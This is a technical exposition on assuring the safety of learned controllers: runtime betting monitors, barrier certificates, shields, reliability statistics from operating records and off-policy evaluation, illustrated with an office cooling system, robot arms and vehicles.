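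The method works like a series of bets against the claim that the controller is behaving as expected. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, illustrate it with a robot climbing a hill. At each step the robot moves forward slightly or slips back by the same distance, and its designers assumed that it slips a quarter of the time. The monitor scores a slip as W = 3/4 and a forward step as W = −1/4. If the designers were right, the average score is zero. The monitor starts with wealth M₀ = 1 and updates it after each step:

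Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ(1 + λₜWₜ₊₁).

The stake λₜ lies between 0 and 1, and the monitor must set it before the next step. With a stake of 0.5, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If slips are as rare as the designers assumed, the wealth tends to shrink. If the robot slips half the time, the wealth grows by about 20 percent every two steps and typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps.

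Ville's inequality gives that threshold its meaning. If the claim is true, the wealth is never negative and its expected value never rises, then

P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

For α = 0.05, the alarm threshold is 20. The inequality holds because no bet is favourable. If a player repeats the game many times, stopping each game if the wealth reaches 20, the average final wealth can't exceed the starting value of 1. If more than 5 percent of the games reached 20, those games alone would bring the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1.

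The guarantee holds for any way of choosing the stakes from past data, but the choice greatly affects how soon the monitor detects a fault. One trial simulated a building's heating system, with 50 runs for each fault. When the heating lost 8 percent of its effect, a monitor that gave more weight to past scores from similar states detected every case. Its median delay was 3,043 observations, which would be about ten and a half days at one observation every five minutes. With a 12 percent loss, the delay fell to 732 observations, or about two and a half days. Monitors that weighted all past scores equally, or gave more weight to recent ones, detected none of these cases. In another test, Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a controller's corrections by 5 percent. This broke the assumed condition at every step, yet each monitor detected the fault in fewer than half the runs.

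### Experiments on learned barrier certificates

The claim under test can be a safety argument for the whole controller, such as a barrier certificate. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that is at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 in every unsafe state. Whenever the plant is in a safe state, the expected value of B at the next step must not exceed its current value. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from the starting state x₀ is at most B(x₀). For example, if B(x₀) is 0.02, that probability is at most 2 percent.

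Engineers often train a neural network to serve as B, and the network may violate the conditions at states they never sampled. A correct certificate can also become wrong when the plant changes. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) uses betting to check such certificates during operation. The score is the change in B from one step to the next. The monitor bets more when B has been rising, and nothing when B has fallen overall in recent steps.

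The first simulations covered two systems with valid certificates, with 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. With α = 5 percent and a constant threshold of 20, the highest alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9 percent in one system and zero in the other. The next simulations tested two invalid certificates, one invalidated by a new disturbance and the other wrong from the start. The alarm rate exceeded 5 percent for 82 percent of the starting states with the first certificate and 79 percent with the second. With a simpler monitor that tracked only the ratio of B to its starting value, those figures were 18 and 24 percent.

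An alarm means that the safety argument has lost support, not necessarily that danger is imminent. In the system with the new disturbance, 47 percent of runs raised an alarm with a threshold that started higher, but no run left the safe region. In the other system, 43 percent of runs became unsafe, and stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23 percent.

The most practical test used a simulated robot arm with a pre-trained policy and three household tasks. The researchers introduced six faults, such as rotating the arm's movement commands or pushing its hand with a constant force. Without an automatic stop, the arm left the permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When an alarm triggered a stop, it left in 19. There were no alarms in the 30 runs without faults. The stop did not help the arm complete its tasks, which it did in 12 of the 180 faulty runs without the stop and 10 with it.

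This result depended on a threshold that was lower early in each run. With that setting, the theoretical upper limit on the false-alarm probability is about 27 percent per run, well above the nominal 10 percent. With a constant threshold, 40 faulty runs still left the workspace, and 65 did when the threshold started high. Some faults were also too fast for any of this evidence to accumulate. On certain tasks, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, less than two seconds at 20 steps a second.

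Cao and colleagues restart the bet for each run, so the false-alarm probability applies to each run separately. An office operator who restarted the monitor every day with α = 0.05 could expect up to 18 false alarms a year. To limit the probability of any false alarm in a year to 5 percent, the operator could divide that 5 percent equally among the 365 days. The threshold would then rise from 20 to 7,300, but a steady fault would take only about three times as long to detect, because wealth grows exponentially during such a fault.

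### Responding in time

An alarm is useful only if the response takes effect before the failure. The lead time must cover the wait for the next reading, the decision to respond, the change of control and the plant's reaction.

If the evidence is weak or the danger is distant, the operator can monitor more closely by saving fuller records, taking readings every minute and checking the sensors. This is a suitable response to input drift, because a false alarm causes little disruption. Closer monitoring does not reduce the immediate risk, so it works only when the operator has hours or days to act.

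The operator can also restrict the controller's actions. In the office building, the operator might require the controller to keep a second chiller running on hot days, or block it from using extreme water settings. Restrictions can take effect at the next decision, but staff need to know which conditions the evidence still covers. They should prepare and test the restrictions beforehand, because restricting the controller can itself push it into unfamiliar states.

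The fallback controller must already be running, receive reliable readings and be able to recover from the state in which it takes over. Suppose a room warms by 0.04 °C a minute and the fallback needs 15 minutes to bring a second chiller into full operation. If the next reading is up to five minutes away, the room could warm by 0.8 °C before the second chiller is fully running. To keep the room within a 25 °C limit, the threshold for switching must therefore be 24.2 °C or lower. A fallback tested only in mild weather may also fail on a hot afternoon.

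Stopping works only if the plant has a safe resting state. The robot arm had one because its brakes could lock the joints, but a moving car does not. A California State Assembly document describes a crash of a Pony.ai self-driving car. A diagnostic function wrongly flagged a harmless rounding difference as an error in the car's location and shut down the driving system, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds.

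The speed of the plant also determines whether a person has time to respond to an alarm. In the robot tests, when an alarm came before the arm left the workspace, it came a median of 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds, earlier. A person could rarely diagnose a fault in that time, so the stop had to be automatic. In the office, someone may have a quarter of an hour. Repairing the learned controller usually takes too long in either case, because engineers need time to assess the new version.

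It is sensible to keep evidence of drift separate from evidence that operation is still safe. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) tested this approach on a medical image classifier. Drift signals indicated when a response might be needed, but a separate check had to confirm that normal operation could continue. Adding heavy noise to the drift signals mainly wasted effort. The total cost of the responses rose by 11 percent, while the lowest accuracy for any group of images fell only from 81 to 79 percent.

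### How a shield limits actions

A shield works at every decision, without waiting for evidence to accumulate. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, published in November, give a clear example. A simulated vehicle has to reach a goal without hitting any of ten round obstacles. Its learned policy chooses a driving or braking force and a turning rate, and the shield checks each choice as follows:

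1. The shield takes the vehicle's position, speed and heading, together with the policy's proposed action.
2. It uses a model of the vehicle to predict the next state.
3. It calculates the safety margin for each obstacle in that state.
4. If every margin is large enough, the proposed action goes ahead unchanged.
5. Otherwise, the shield substitutes the acceptable action closest to the proposal.

The margin is the distance to the obstacle minus the distance the vehicle needs to stop:

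h = d − mv²/(2F).

Here d is the distance to the obstacle's edge, m the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. The last term comes from equating the vehicle's kinetic energy, mv²/2, with F × s, the energy that braking removes over a distance s.

A 1 kg vehicle moving at 2 m/s with a braking force of 2 N needs 1 metre to stop. If the obstacle is 1.5 metres away, h is 0.5 metres. The shield also limits how fast this margin may shrink, by requiring

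hₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − γ)hₜ,

where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, the next margin must be at least 0.4 metres. Engineers call a function used in this way a control barrier function. It restricts individual actions, whereas a barrier certificate supports a claim about the controller's behaviour over time.

This design works only if every safe state offers at least one action that keeps the vehicle safe. Many plants lack a simple formula for such states, so some shields use the fallback controller to find them. Before each action, the software simulates taking it and then handing control to the fallback. If the fallback would keep the plant safe, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback takes over at once, from a state that the previous check confirmed as recoverable. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes a common simpler rule, which uses the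 learned action while a calculated safety margin exceeds a minimum and the fallback otherwise.

A shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model and its readings, and shields for complicated tasks may reduce accidents without preventing all of them. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a shield for a robot arm reduced the share of runs with a collision from 66 to 27 percent, with no significant change in how often the arm completed its task. The improvement was large, but an operator could not treat the shield as proof that the arm was safe.

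### Shields that become outdated

The braking formula uses the vehicle's mass and braking force, and both can change. Suppose worn brakes deliver 1 N while the shield still calculates with 2 N. At 2 m/s the vehicle now needs 2 metres to stop, but the shield doesn't require full braking until the vehicle is 1 metre from the obstacle. Even if the shield followed its rule correctly, the vehicle would hit the obstacle at about 1.4 m/s.

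Stolz and colleagues tested this problem. They trained five policies with a mass of 1 and braking and driving forces of 2, then varied the forces from 0.5 to 3.5 and the mass from 0.4 to 1.6. Each policy drove 100 runs in every configuration. With the original shield, collisions occurred mainly when the braking force was low or the mass was high. When they gave the shield the new values, the collisions disappeared in every configuration, without any change to the policies.

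When the brakes were weak, the updated shield had to allow for longer braking distances, so it intervened more often and restricted the vehicle more. With strong brakes, the update gave the policy more freedom, and the vehicle reached its goal more often. Stolz and colleagues also tried training the policies further with the updated shield, or retraining them from scratch. Both helped when the driving force was high but made little difference in many other configurations. They attribute the small effect partly to the simplicity of the task and expect larger effects in more complex systems.

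The simulation had no random disturbances, and the shield received the exact new mass and braking force. A real operator has to notice the wear and measure it. The operator can give the shield pessimistic values from the start, such as the weakest braking force expected before the next service. This handles moderate wear, but allowing for very large changes would make the vehicle too cautious to be useful. The operator therefore also needs to review the shield's values after any repair, added load or failed brake test. Between inspections, the cumulative-sum test can track the prediction errors discussed earlier. If the vehicle slows down less than the model predicts each time it brakes, the test can detect the discrepancy before the vehicle has to make an emergency stop.

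In the office, the equivalent danger is a shield that assumes the chiller is clean. It may approve a late start to cooling on a hot afternoon because its model shows enough capacity to recover. If the chiller has lost a fifth of its capacity, that approval is wrong. A locked controller needs this maintenance too, and the need is greater if live learning could make the controller unstable.

### Why a falling intervention rate is weak evidence of safety

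A decline in shield interventions sometimes means that the controller is improving, but it can also mean that the shield is using incorrect information. In the vehicle experiment, when the brakes were weak, the outdated shield intervened less often than the updated one because its information about the brakes was wrong, and the vehicle collided with obstacles.

The intervention rate also depends on the shield's design. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) presents a shield that accounts for the later corrections its current choice will require. In 100 simulated collision-avoidance cases, it intervened about half as much as a conventional shield while maintaining the same safety conditions. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three shields that rely on a fallback controller and explains that one can leave more actions unchanged than another while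 each preserves its own safety guarantee. So if interventions fall after an operator installs a new shield, the operator learns little about the policy from the drop.

Easier conditions have the same effect. Suppose the office shield changes 20 percent of the decisions on hot afternoons with high load, and 1 percent of all others. The overall rate is then 2 percent in a July with ten hot days and 1 percent in an October with none. The rate has halved although the controller, the shield and the plant are the same. Comparing rates within each situation avoids this mistake.

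Training also affects how often the shield intervenes. A shield that substitutes the nearest safe action can turn many unsafe proposals into the same safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains that these proposals then earn the same reward, so training does little to steer the policy toward the less dangerous ones. The policy can perform well with the shield and still be unsafe without it. Engineers often add a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, which can teach the policy to make proposals that are safer by the shield's standard. If the shield's model is wrong, the policy can learn to make dangerous proposals that the shield lets through, and interventions will decline while the danger remains.

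A rising rate isn't necessarily bad either. In the vehicle experiment, lower mass and greater driving force led to more interventions, but the vehicle still reached its goal about as often or more often. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) treats a shield's activation as the safety layer working as intended, and finds it more useful to record which rule triggered it. Its shield for simulated glucose control has separate rules for dangerous glucose levels and for exceeding a budget of interventions. If the budget rule activates often, the policy has not learned when to do nothing, and a combined count would not reveal this.

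The office operator can make the rate more informative by replaying old proposals through one fixed, up-to-date version of the shield. This removes the effect of changes to the shield, though the logged states still reflect the corrections made at the time. The operator should also check how close the rooms came to their limits after decisions that the shield did not change. If interventions fall while those margins shrink, the shield is probably failing to intervene when it should.

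## How much confidence a record of past decisions justifies

When a controller runs for months without trouble, the operator can use its record of good decisions to calculate an upper limit on its failure rate, which is the probability that a single decision fails. This limit is much looser for rare situations than for common ones. In the office example, a decision fails if a room then leaves its permitted range of 21 to 25 °C.

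### What a failure-free record shows

Suppose every decision has the same probability p of failing, and no decision affects the others. The probability of n decisions in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A controller with a high failure rate is unlikely to get through a long run, so a long run is evidence against a high rate. To find the limit, the operator looks for the failure rate at which the run would have had only a 5 percent chance of happening:

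(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so

n ≈ 3/p.

To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the operator therefore needs about 30,000 decisions without a failure. At 288 decisions a day, that takes 104 days.

A situation that makes up 1 percent of those 30,000 decisions occurs only 300 times, so even with no failures, the operator can claim only that its failure rate is below about 1 percent. That bound is a hundred times weaker than the one for all the decisions together. Hot afternoons with high load account for 960 decisions a year, so the operator would need 31 failure-free years to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 for them. If the 104 days run from November to February, the record contains no hot afternoons.

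Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95 percent confidence" means a controller with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. The probability that this particular controller's rate is below the limit is a different quantity, which depends on how plausible a low rate was before the record began.

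### Updating an estimate as results arrive

To calculate that second probability, the operator has to start with a belief about the failure rate and revise it as results arrive. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, which gives each possible rate p a weight proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹.

The probability of a record with k failures in n decisions is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying the two gives another Beta distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. Its average is

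(a + k)/(a + b + n).

The starting values a and b therefore act like counts of imaginary failures and successes, respectively. With a = b = 1, every failure rate is equally plausible at the start.

After 300 decisions without a failure, this gives an average failure rate of 1/302, or 0.33 percent, and a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 1 percent, almost exactly the limit from the first method. If one of the 300 decisions fails, the average doubles to 0.66 percent and the limit rises to about 1.6 percent.

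The same starting belief also gives the probability that the next m decisions all succeed after n successes:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

When m equals n, this is about one half. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the same rule for systems that run continuously. If an observer knows only that a system has run for some period without failing, they can give only even odds that it will run that long again without failing. So after 104 days without a failure, the office operator can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, but has only an even chance of another 104 days without one. Both can be true because, at 288 decisions a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means a failure about every 35 days.

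### A separate estimate for each situation

CUBICS, the method that Herd and colleagues published in August 2026, keeps a separate Beta estimate for each situation. For a situation with r successes and s failures, its standard settings give an estimated success rate E and an uncertainty u:

E = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2),  u = 2/(r + s + 2).

The uncertainty measures how much of the estimate still comes from the starting assumption. It is 1 when there are no data and approaches 0 as data accumulate. If the situation is unclear, the method divides each observation among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities, as with the humid and dry labels in the example record. An overall estimate then weights each situation's estimate by how often that situation occurs.

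The table applies these formulas to a year in the office building. It assumes that the year's only failures were the 12 from the earlier example, all on hot afternoons with one chiller out of service. There is a 95 percent probability that the true failure rate is below the value in the last column.

| Situation | Decisions | Failures | Estimated failure rate | Uncertainty u | 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
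| Hot, high load, all chillers available | 912 | 0 | 0.11% | 0.002 | 0.33% |
| Hot, high load, one chiller out | 48 | 12 | 26% | 0.04 | 37% |
| All other conditions | 104,160 | 0 | 0.001% | 0.00002 | 0.003% |
| Whole year, pooled | 105,120 | 12 | 0.012% | 0.00002 | 0.018% |

The pooled failure rate doesn't show that the controller fails more often when a chiller is out of service, and it also depends on how often each situation occurs. If a chiller is out on twice as many hot afternoons next year, the overall failure rate will nearly double even if the controller stays the same.

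Herd and colleagues first checked the method on simulated data with eight situations and known failure rates. After 5,000 trials, the estimates were close to the true values, though those for rare situations still had the widest ranges. This confirmed that the calculation works when its assumptions hold.

The program that detects people in road images had a pooled recall (the share of people it found) of 0.653, with an uncertainty of about 0.0001. Its estimated recall in fog at dawn or dusk was 0.25, based on 22 observations, with an uncertainty of 0.083. The Beta distribution for those observations gives a 95 percent probability that the true recall in such fog is between 0.10 and 0.44. That whole range is below the pooled figure, so the data are good evidence that the program does worse in such fog, though how much worse remains uncertain.

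The weighted total and the pooled estimate were both 0.653, but the weighted total's uncertainty was 21 times as large. Unlike the pooled estimate, it accounts for how few cases some situations have and for uncertainty about how often each situation occurs.

The starting assumption made little difference where data were plentiful. When Herd and colleagues raised the assumed recall from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimate for clear days changed by only 0.0004, while the estimate for fog rose from 0.217 to 0.283. In the most extreme case, the images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the program missed it. The method estimated a recall of one third, with an uncertainty of 0.67. That estimate comes almost entirely from the starting assumption, so an operator should treat such a situation as untested.

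Even a few wrong labels visibly raised the fog estimate, but they did less harm where data were plentiful. When Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-day evidence into snowy nights, which already had many cases, the snowy-night estimate rose only moderately. The ranking of situations by risk stayed the same at realistic error rates, and the researchers conclude that wrong labels mostly make the results resemble the pooled estimate. This is only partly reassuring for rare situations. The 42 mislabelled cases that would double the fog estimate would also cut its uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.03, so the wrong estimate would seem better supported than the right one.

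The test covered a perception component, not a whole controller. Each person in an image was a separate trial, and a miss had no effect on the next image. The results therefore don't show how often missed detections would lead to bad driving decisions. Herd and colleagues leave combining several components to future work.

### Widening use in stages

Operators of new systems often can't gather enough evidence of safety before putting them into service, so they commonly start small and expand as safe operation accumulates. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) call this confidence bootstrapping and calculate how far operators can safely expand at each stage.

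The calculation starts with P, the assessor's confidence, before operation begins, that the system has no design fault that could ever cause a mishap. If it does have such faults, nobody knows its failure rate, so the method uses whichever rate gives the lowest confidence in the future. Let y be the probability that a system with that rate would have survived the operation so far. The confidence that the system will get through k times as much further operation is then

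C = [P + (1 − P)yᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)y],

with y chosen to make C as small as possible.

For P = 0.9 and k = 5, the worst value of y is about 0.7. A faulty system of this kind has a 70 percent chance of surviving the past period but a 17 percent chance of surviving another five such periods. This gives C = 0.94, so two months without a mishap support 94 percent confidence that the next ten will also pass without one, provided the assessor was right to start at 90 percent.

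The assessor needs more initial confidence, P, to look further ahead. To be 95 percent sure of a further period one fifth as long as the past one, the assessor needs P = 0.5. An equally long period requires 0.82, and one five times as long requires 0.92.

If the operator keeps adding vehicles or buildings, the same amount of future operation takes less calendar time. With steady growth, total operation grows as the square of time, so the period the evidence covers is √(k + 1) − 1 times the period so far. For k = 5, one year of safe operation covers only about another year and a half. A sudden expansion shortens the covered period further. In one example, a manufacturer's doubling of self-driving vehicle production after five years cuts it from 7.2 years to 5.8.

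In another example, the assessor of a small test fleet is 80 percent confident that the accident rate is very low, and wants 90 percent confidence that each stage will pass without an accident. One vehicle runs for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. If they are free of accidents, these 13 vehicle-months justify another 39, or 4.3 months for nine vehicles.

Aircraft show why this more modest goal is useful. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000 flights, while an aircraft type may make 100 million or more over its lifetime. The tests can't support confidence in the entire lifetime, but they can support confidence in the first six months of service with a small fleet. The flights made in those months then provide evidence for the next six.

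The first stage depends entirely on P, because there is no operating record yet to correct it. If the assessor was too optimistic, the people near the first vehicles bear the risk. The argument no longer holds after a single mishap, since P was the probability that none could ever happen. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, because a serious accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be a strong warning about a vehicle that is supposed to have fewer than one in 100 million kilometres.

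Few assessors would put much confidence in a complex learned controller having a failure rate of exactly zero. Bishop and colleagues suggest using confidence in a very low rate instead. The formula then works as an approximation for short periods. Over longer periods, the method can't support a better prediction than that low rate allows, no matter how much safe operation follows, unless the assessor adds other evidence.

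An office operator could use this method to extend a controller from one building to several similar ones. The method doesn't justify extending it from mild weather to hot afternoons, because the past decisions must be a fair sample of the future ones. The operator would need separate evidence for hot afternoons and another cautious first stage.

### When a long record is weak evidence

All these calculations treat decisions as independent trials, but successive decisions in a control loop share weather, equipment and the effects of earlier actions. The 960 decisions on hot afternoons come from only 20 afternoons. If decisions on the same afternoon tend to succeed or fail together, the record is closer to 20 trials than to 960. A year without failures then only limits the chance of trouble on a hot afternoon to about 14 percent. The 48 decisions with a chiller out of service could all come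 from one afternoon, and the 26 percent estimate would then be based on a single event.

Even a small doubt about whether runs are independent can greatly weaken the claim that a failure-free record supports. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, considered software that has completed 100,000 runs without a failure. An assessor who is certain the runs are independent can claim, with 99 percent confidence, a failure rate below 4.7 in 100,000. If the same assessor allows a 0.35 percent chance that failures cluster, the limit rises to 1 in 10.

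The change is so large because, in the worst case, the runs either all succeed or all fail, so 100,000 successes are no more informative than one. This explanation fits a long record of successes as well as a short one, while independent runs with any fixed failure rate above zero become less likely to produce such a record as it grows. Confidence in the software can therefore eventually fall as successes accumulate. In practice, the inputs may all have been easy, or the software that checks the results may be missing failures.

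If the software might have no faults, more successes keep raising confidence, but only up to a ceiling. With 70 percent initial confidence in perfection and a 10 percent chance of clustering, where all runs share one outcome, the ceiling is about 87.5 percent. A few isolated failures can help in the long run, because a mixed record rules out clustering.

Bishop and colleagues, by contrast, regard independence as an acceptable approximation when mishaps are rare. The worst case that Salako and Zhao describe is extreme, and an operator can make it less plausible by checking that the record includes difficult conditions and that the sensors would have detected a failure. Counting days or afternoons instead of single decisions also helps. For example, 104 days without a failure limit the chance of a failure on any one day to 2.8 percent.

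The failure rate also has to stay the same. CUBICS gives old observations as much weight as new ones, which Herd and colleagues acknowledge can produce overconfident estimates when performance drifts. Reducing the weight of old evidence would help, but it makes more sense to base the reduction on measured wear, repairs and prediction errors than on the calendar. If evidence lost 10 percent of its weight each month, last July's 960 hot-afternoon decisions would count as only 271 by the following July, and the limit on their failure rate would rise from 0.3 to 1.1 percent, which may be too pessimistic for a plant that has barely changed.

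A change to the controller raises the same problem more abruptly. With monthly batch updates, each version makes 8,760 decisions, and if none of them fails, they support the claim that its failure rate is below about 1 in 2,900. If the controller instead learns after every step, each version makes only one decision, and a success shows only that its failure rate is below 95 percent. Any stronger claim has to use evidence from earlier versions. Methods such as the one in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) give that evidence partial weight, and a later section discusses when that is reasonable.

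Finally, the operator has to recognise failures when they happen. If the sensors detect only half of the failures, 30,000 decisions without a recorded failure support a limit of 1 in 5,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. The operator can't make this correction without knowing what share the sensors detect. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests practical, so doubts about whether the test software recognises failures now matter more.

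A plain count also gives all failures equal weight. Herd and colleagues note that missing a nearby pedestrian in full view is worse than missing a distant one who is mostly hidden. An office operator could keep separate counts for rooms that exceed the limit by half a degree and by five degrees. The vehicle example from Salako and Muhammad showed that leaving out the type of failure can make even a cautious calculation overconfident.

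### Failure rates too low to demonstrate

The classic objection to relying on a record of operation is that some failure rates are too low to demonstrate this way. Civil aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. An observer with no prior knowledge would need to see a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of another billion, by the even-odds rule that Littlewood and Strigini derived. One aircraft flying continuously would take about 114,000 years to log those hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, also concludes that statistical testing can't establish such low rates. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recognises the difficulty.

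Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't remove the problem, because the remaining faults rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. The total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 71 times after 130. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

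The main reply is that an assessor rarely starts with no knowledge. Design reviews, proofs, simulation and experience with similar systems can all justify some confidence before operation begins. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a very low target ε, and wants to be 95 percent confident that it is below a less demanding limit p. In the least favourable case, a good controller fails at exactly the rate ε and a bad one at a rate just above p. After n decisions without a failure, the odds that the controller is good are

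θ/(1 − θ) × [(1 − ε)/(1 − p)]ⁿ.

For 95 percent confidence, these odds must reach 19 to 1, which requires

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ]/(p − ε).

An assessor who starts with 90 percent confidence has odds of 9 to 1, so the record only has to double them. For an assessor who starts with 10 percent confidence, the record has to multiply the odds by 171. In the office, with a target of 1 in a million and a limit of 1 in 10,000, the first assessor needs about 7,500 decisions, or 26 days. The second needs about 52,000, or 180 days. The method that used no prior knowledge required 104 days.

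Zhao and colleagues applied this method to self-driving cars. Without prior knowledge, the method requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than the average American driver. Starting with 90 percent confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than the average driver lowers the requirement to 69 million miles, while starting with 10 percent confidence raises it to 476 million.

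Prior evidence reduces the amount of testing needed, but it also increases how much testing a failure adds. For a stricter limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the assessor with 90 percent initial confidence needs about 186 million miles without a fatality. A single fatality raises the total to 3.88 billion miles. A fatality is very unlikely in a car as safe as the assessor believed, so it is strong evidence against that belief. No number of safe miles can support a claim that the rate is below ε, because the assessor gave no reason to expect a lower rate.

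A cautious calculation is also cautious only for the claim it was made to assess. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that the least favourable prior belief for a limit on the failure rate differs from the one for a future period without failures. Zhao and colleagues warn that using one in place of the other always makes the result too optimistic. An office operator who wants to know both the failure rate and the chance of a summer without failures needs two calculations.

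Assessors' initial confidence can also be badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both systems had gone through expensive development and checking. A record of successful projects also gives limited support for confidence in the next one. By the Beta update, ten successes in ten projects give an 11 in 12 chance that the next will succeed, even if all the projects are alike.

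Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini said they had not set a universal limit on what could be demonstrated. The limit depends on the system, the evidence available and the required failure rate. For the office, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can be demonstrated in ordinary weather, and an occasional warm room does little harm. Where failures are more serious, the best source of prior confidence is often a shield or fallback controller simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. That confidence is justified only while the shield's information about the plant is correct.

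## Improving the controller from its records before changing it

Decision records show how the controller that made the decisions performed. To improve on it, an operator has to estimate how a different policy would have done in the same circumstances, preferably before that policy acts on the plant. The operator can usually make this estimate from the records only if the new policy is fairly close to the old one.

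### Estimating a new policy's results

The standard method, importance weighting, reuses the old outcomes but changes how much each one counts. If the new policy would choose an action more often than the old one did, the outcomes of that action count for more. Let xᵢ be the circumstances of decision i, aᵢ the action and rᵢ the outcome. Each record gets the weight

wᵢ = π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | xᵢ),

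where the two terms are the probabilities that the new and old policies choose that action in those circumstances. The estimated average outcome under the new policy is

V = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ.

*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) sets out when an old policy's records can be used to evaluate a new one. The operator must know the probabilities with which the old policy chose its actions, and that policy must have given some chance to every action the new one might take. The outcome must depend only on the circumstances and the action, and nothing outside the record may have influenced both the choice and the outcome.

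Suppose the office controller set the chilled water to 6.0 °C with probability 0.8 and to 5.5 °C with probability 0.2. Ten decisions in one situation include eight at 6.0 °C, which averaged 180 kW of cooling power, and two at 5.5 °C, which averaged 170 kW. A new policy would choose 5.5 °C with probability 0.9. The eight records get a weight of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 each and the two get 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 each, so the estimate is

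(8 × 0.125 × 180 + 2 × 4.5 × 170)/10 = 171 kW.

Two records carry nine tenths of the weight here. The effective sample size, which *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) recommends as a routine check, shows how little evidence remains:

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ² = 10²/40.6 ≈ 2.5.

The ten decisions are worth about two and a half made by the new policy itself.

The problem is worse with the 5 percent exploration described earlier, which gave each of ten alternatives a probability of 0.005. If the new policy always takes one of those alternatives, the year's 960 hot-afternoon decisions contain about five usable records, each with a weight of 200. If there happen to be seven, all at 170 kW, the formula gives 248 kW. Dividing by the total weight instead of n corrects this to 170 kW, but the estimate still depends on only seven decisions.

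In a control loop, each action also changes the later states, so engineers have to weight whole sequences. The weight of an afternoon with 48 decisions is the product of 48 weights. Suppose the new policy copies the old controller's preferred setting at every step except one, where it takes a particular alternative. The old controller would produce that exact sequence with probability 0.95⁴⁷ × 0.005, or about once in 2,200 afternoons. With 20 hot afternoons a year, it would take more than a century on average to get one usable record.

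Medical researchers often face this problem because they can't freely try out treatments. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee, 2026) tested a treatment policy on the records of 500 patients and found an effective sample size of 1.9. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) covered 44,894 stroke patients with only two decisions for each, yet the effective sample size was about 94 patients, or 0.21 percent of the total.

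Both therefore used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict the eventual result of taking an action and then following the new policy. It uses all the records, but the model has to extrapolate where the new policy's choices are rare in them. Rhee also tried the common shortcut of taking the new policy's value from the estimates learned in training. In about 450 training runs, the shortcut gave values 5 to 131 times as large as fitted Q-evaluation did, which is a good reason for operators not to accept a training program's own forecast of how much its policy will save.

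### Actions the old policy never tried

Importance weighting can give a wrong estimate without any warning when the new policy would take an action the old one never tried. Suppose the old policy always chose 6.0 °C and used 180 kW, and the new one would choose 6.0 °C 60 percent of the time and 5.0 °C the other 40 percent. Every record gets a weight of 0.6, so the estimate is 108 kW. The apparent 40 percent saving arises because the formula counts the untried action as using no power. Dividing the weighted sum by the total weight, instead of by the number of records, gives 180 kW, which is the old policy's result.

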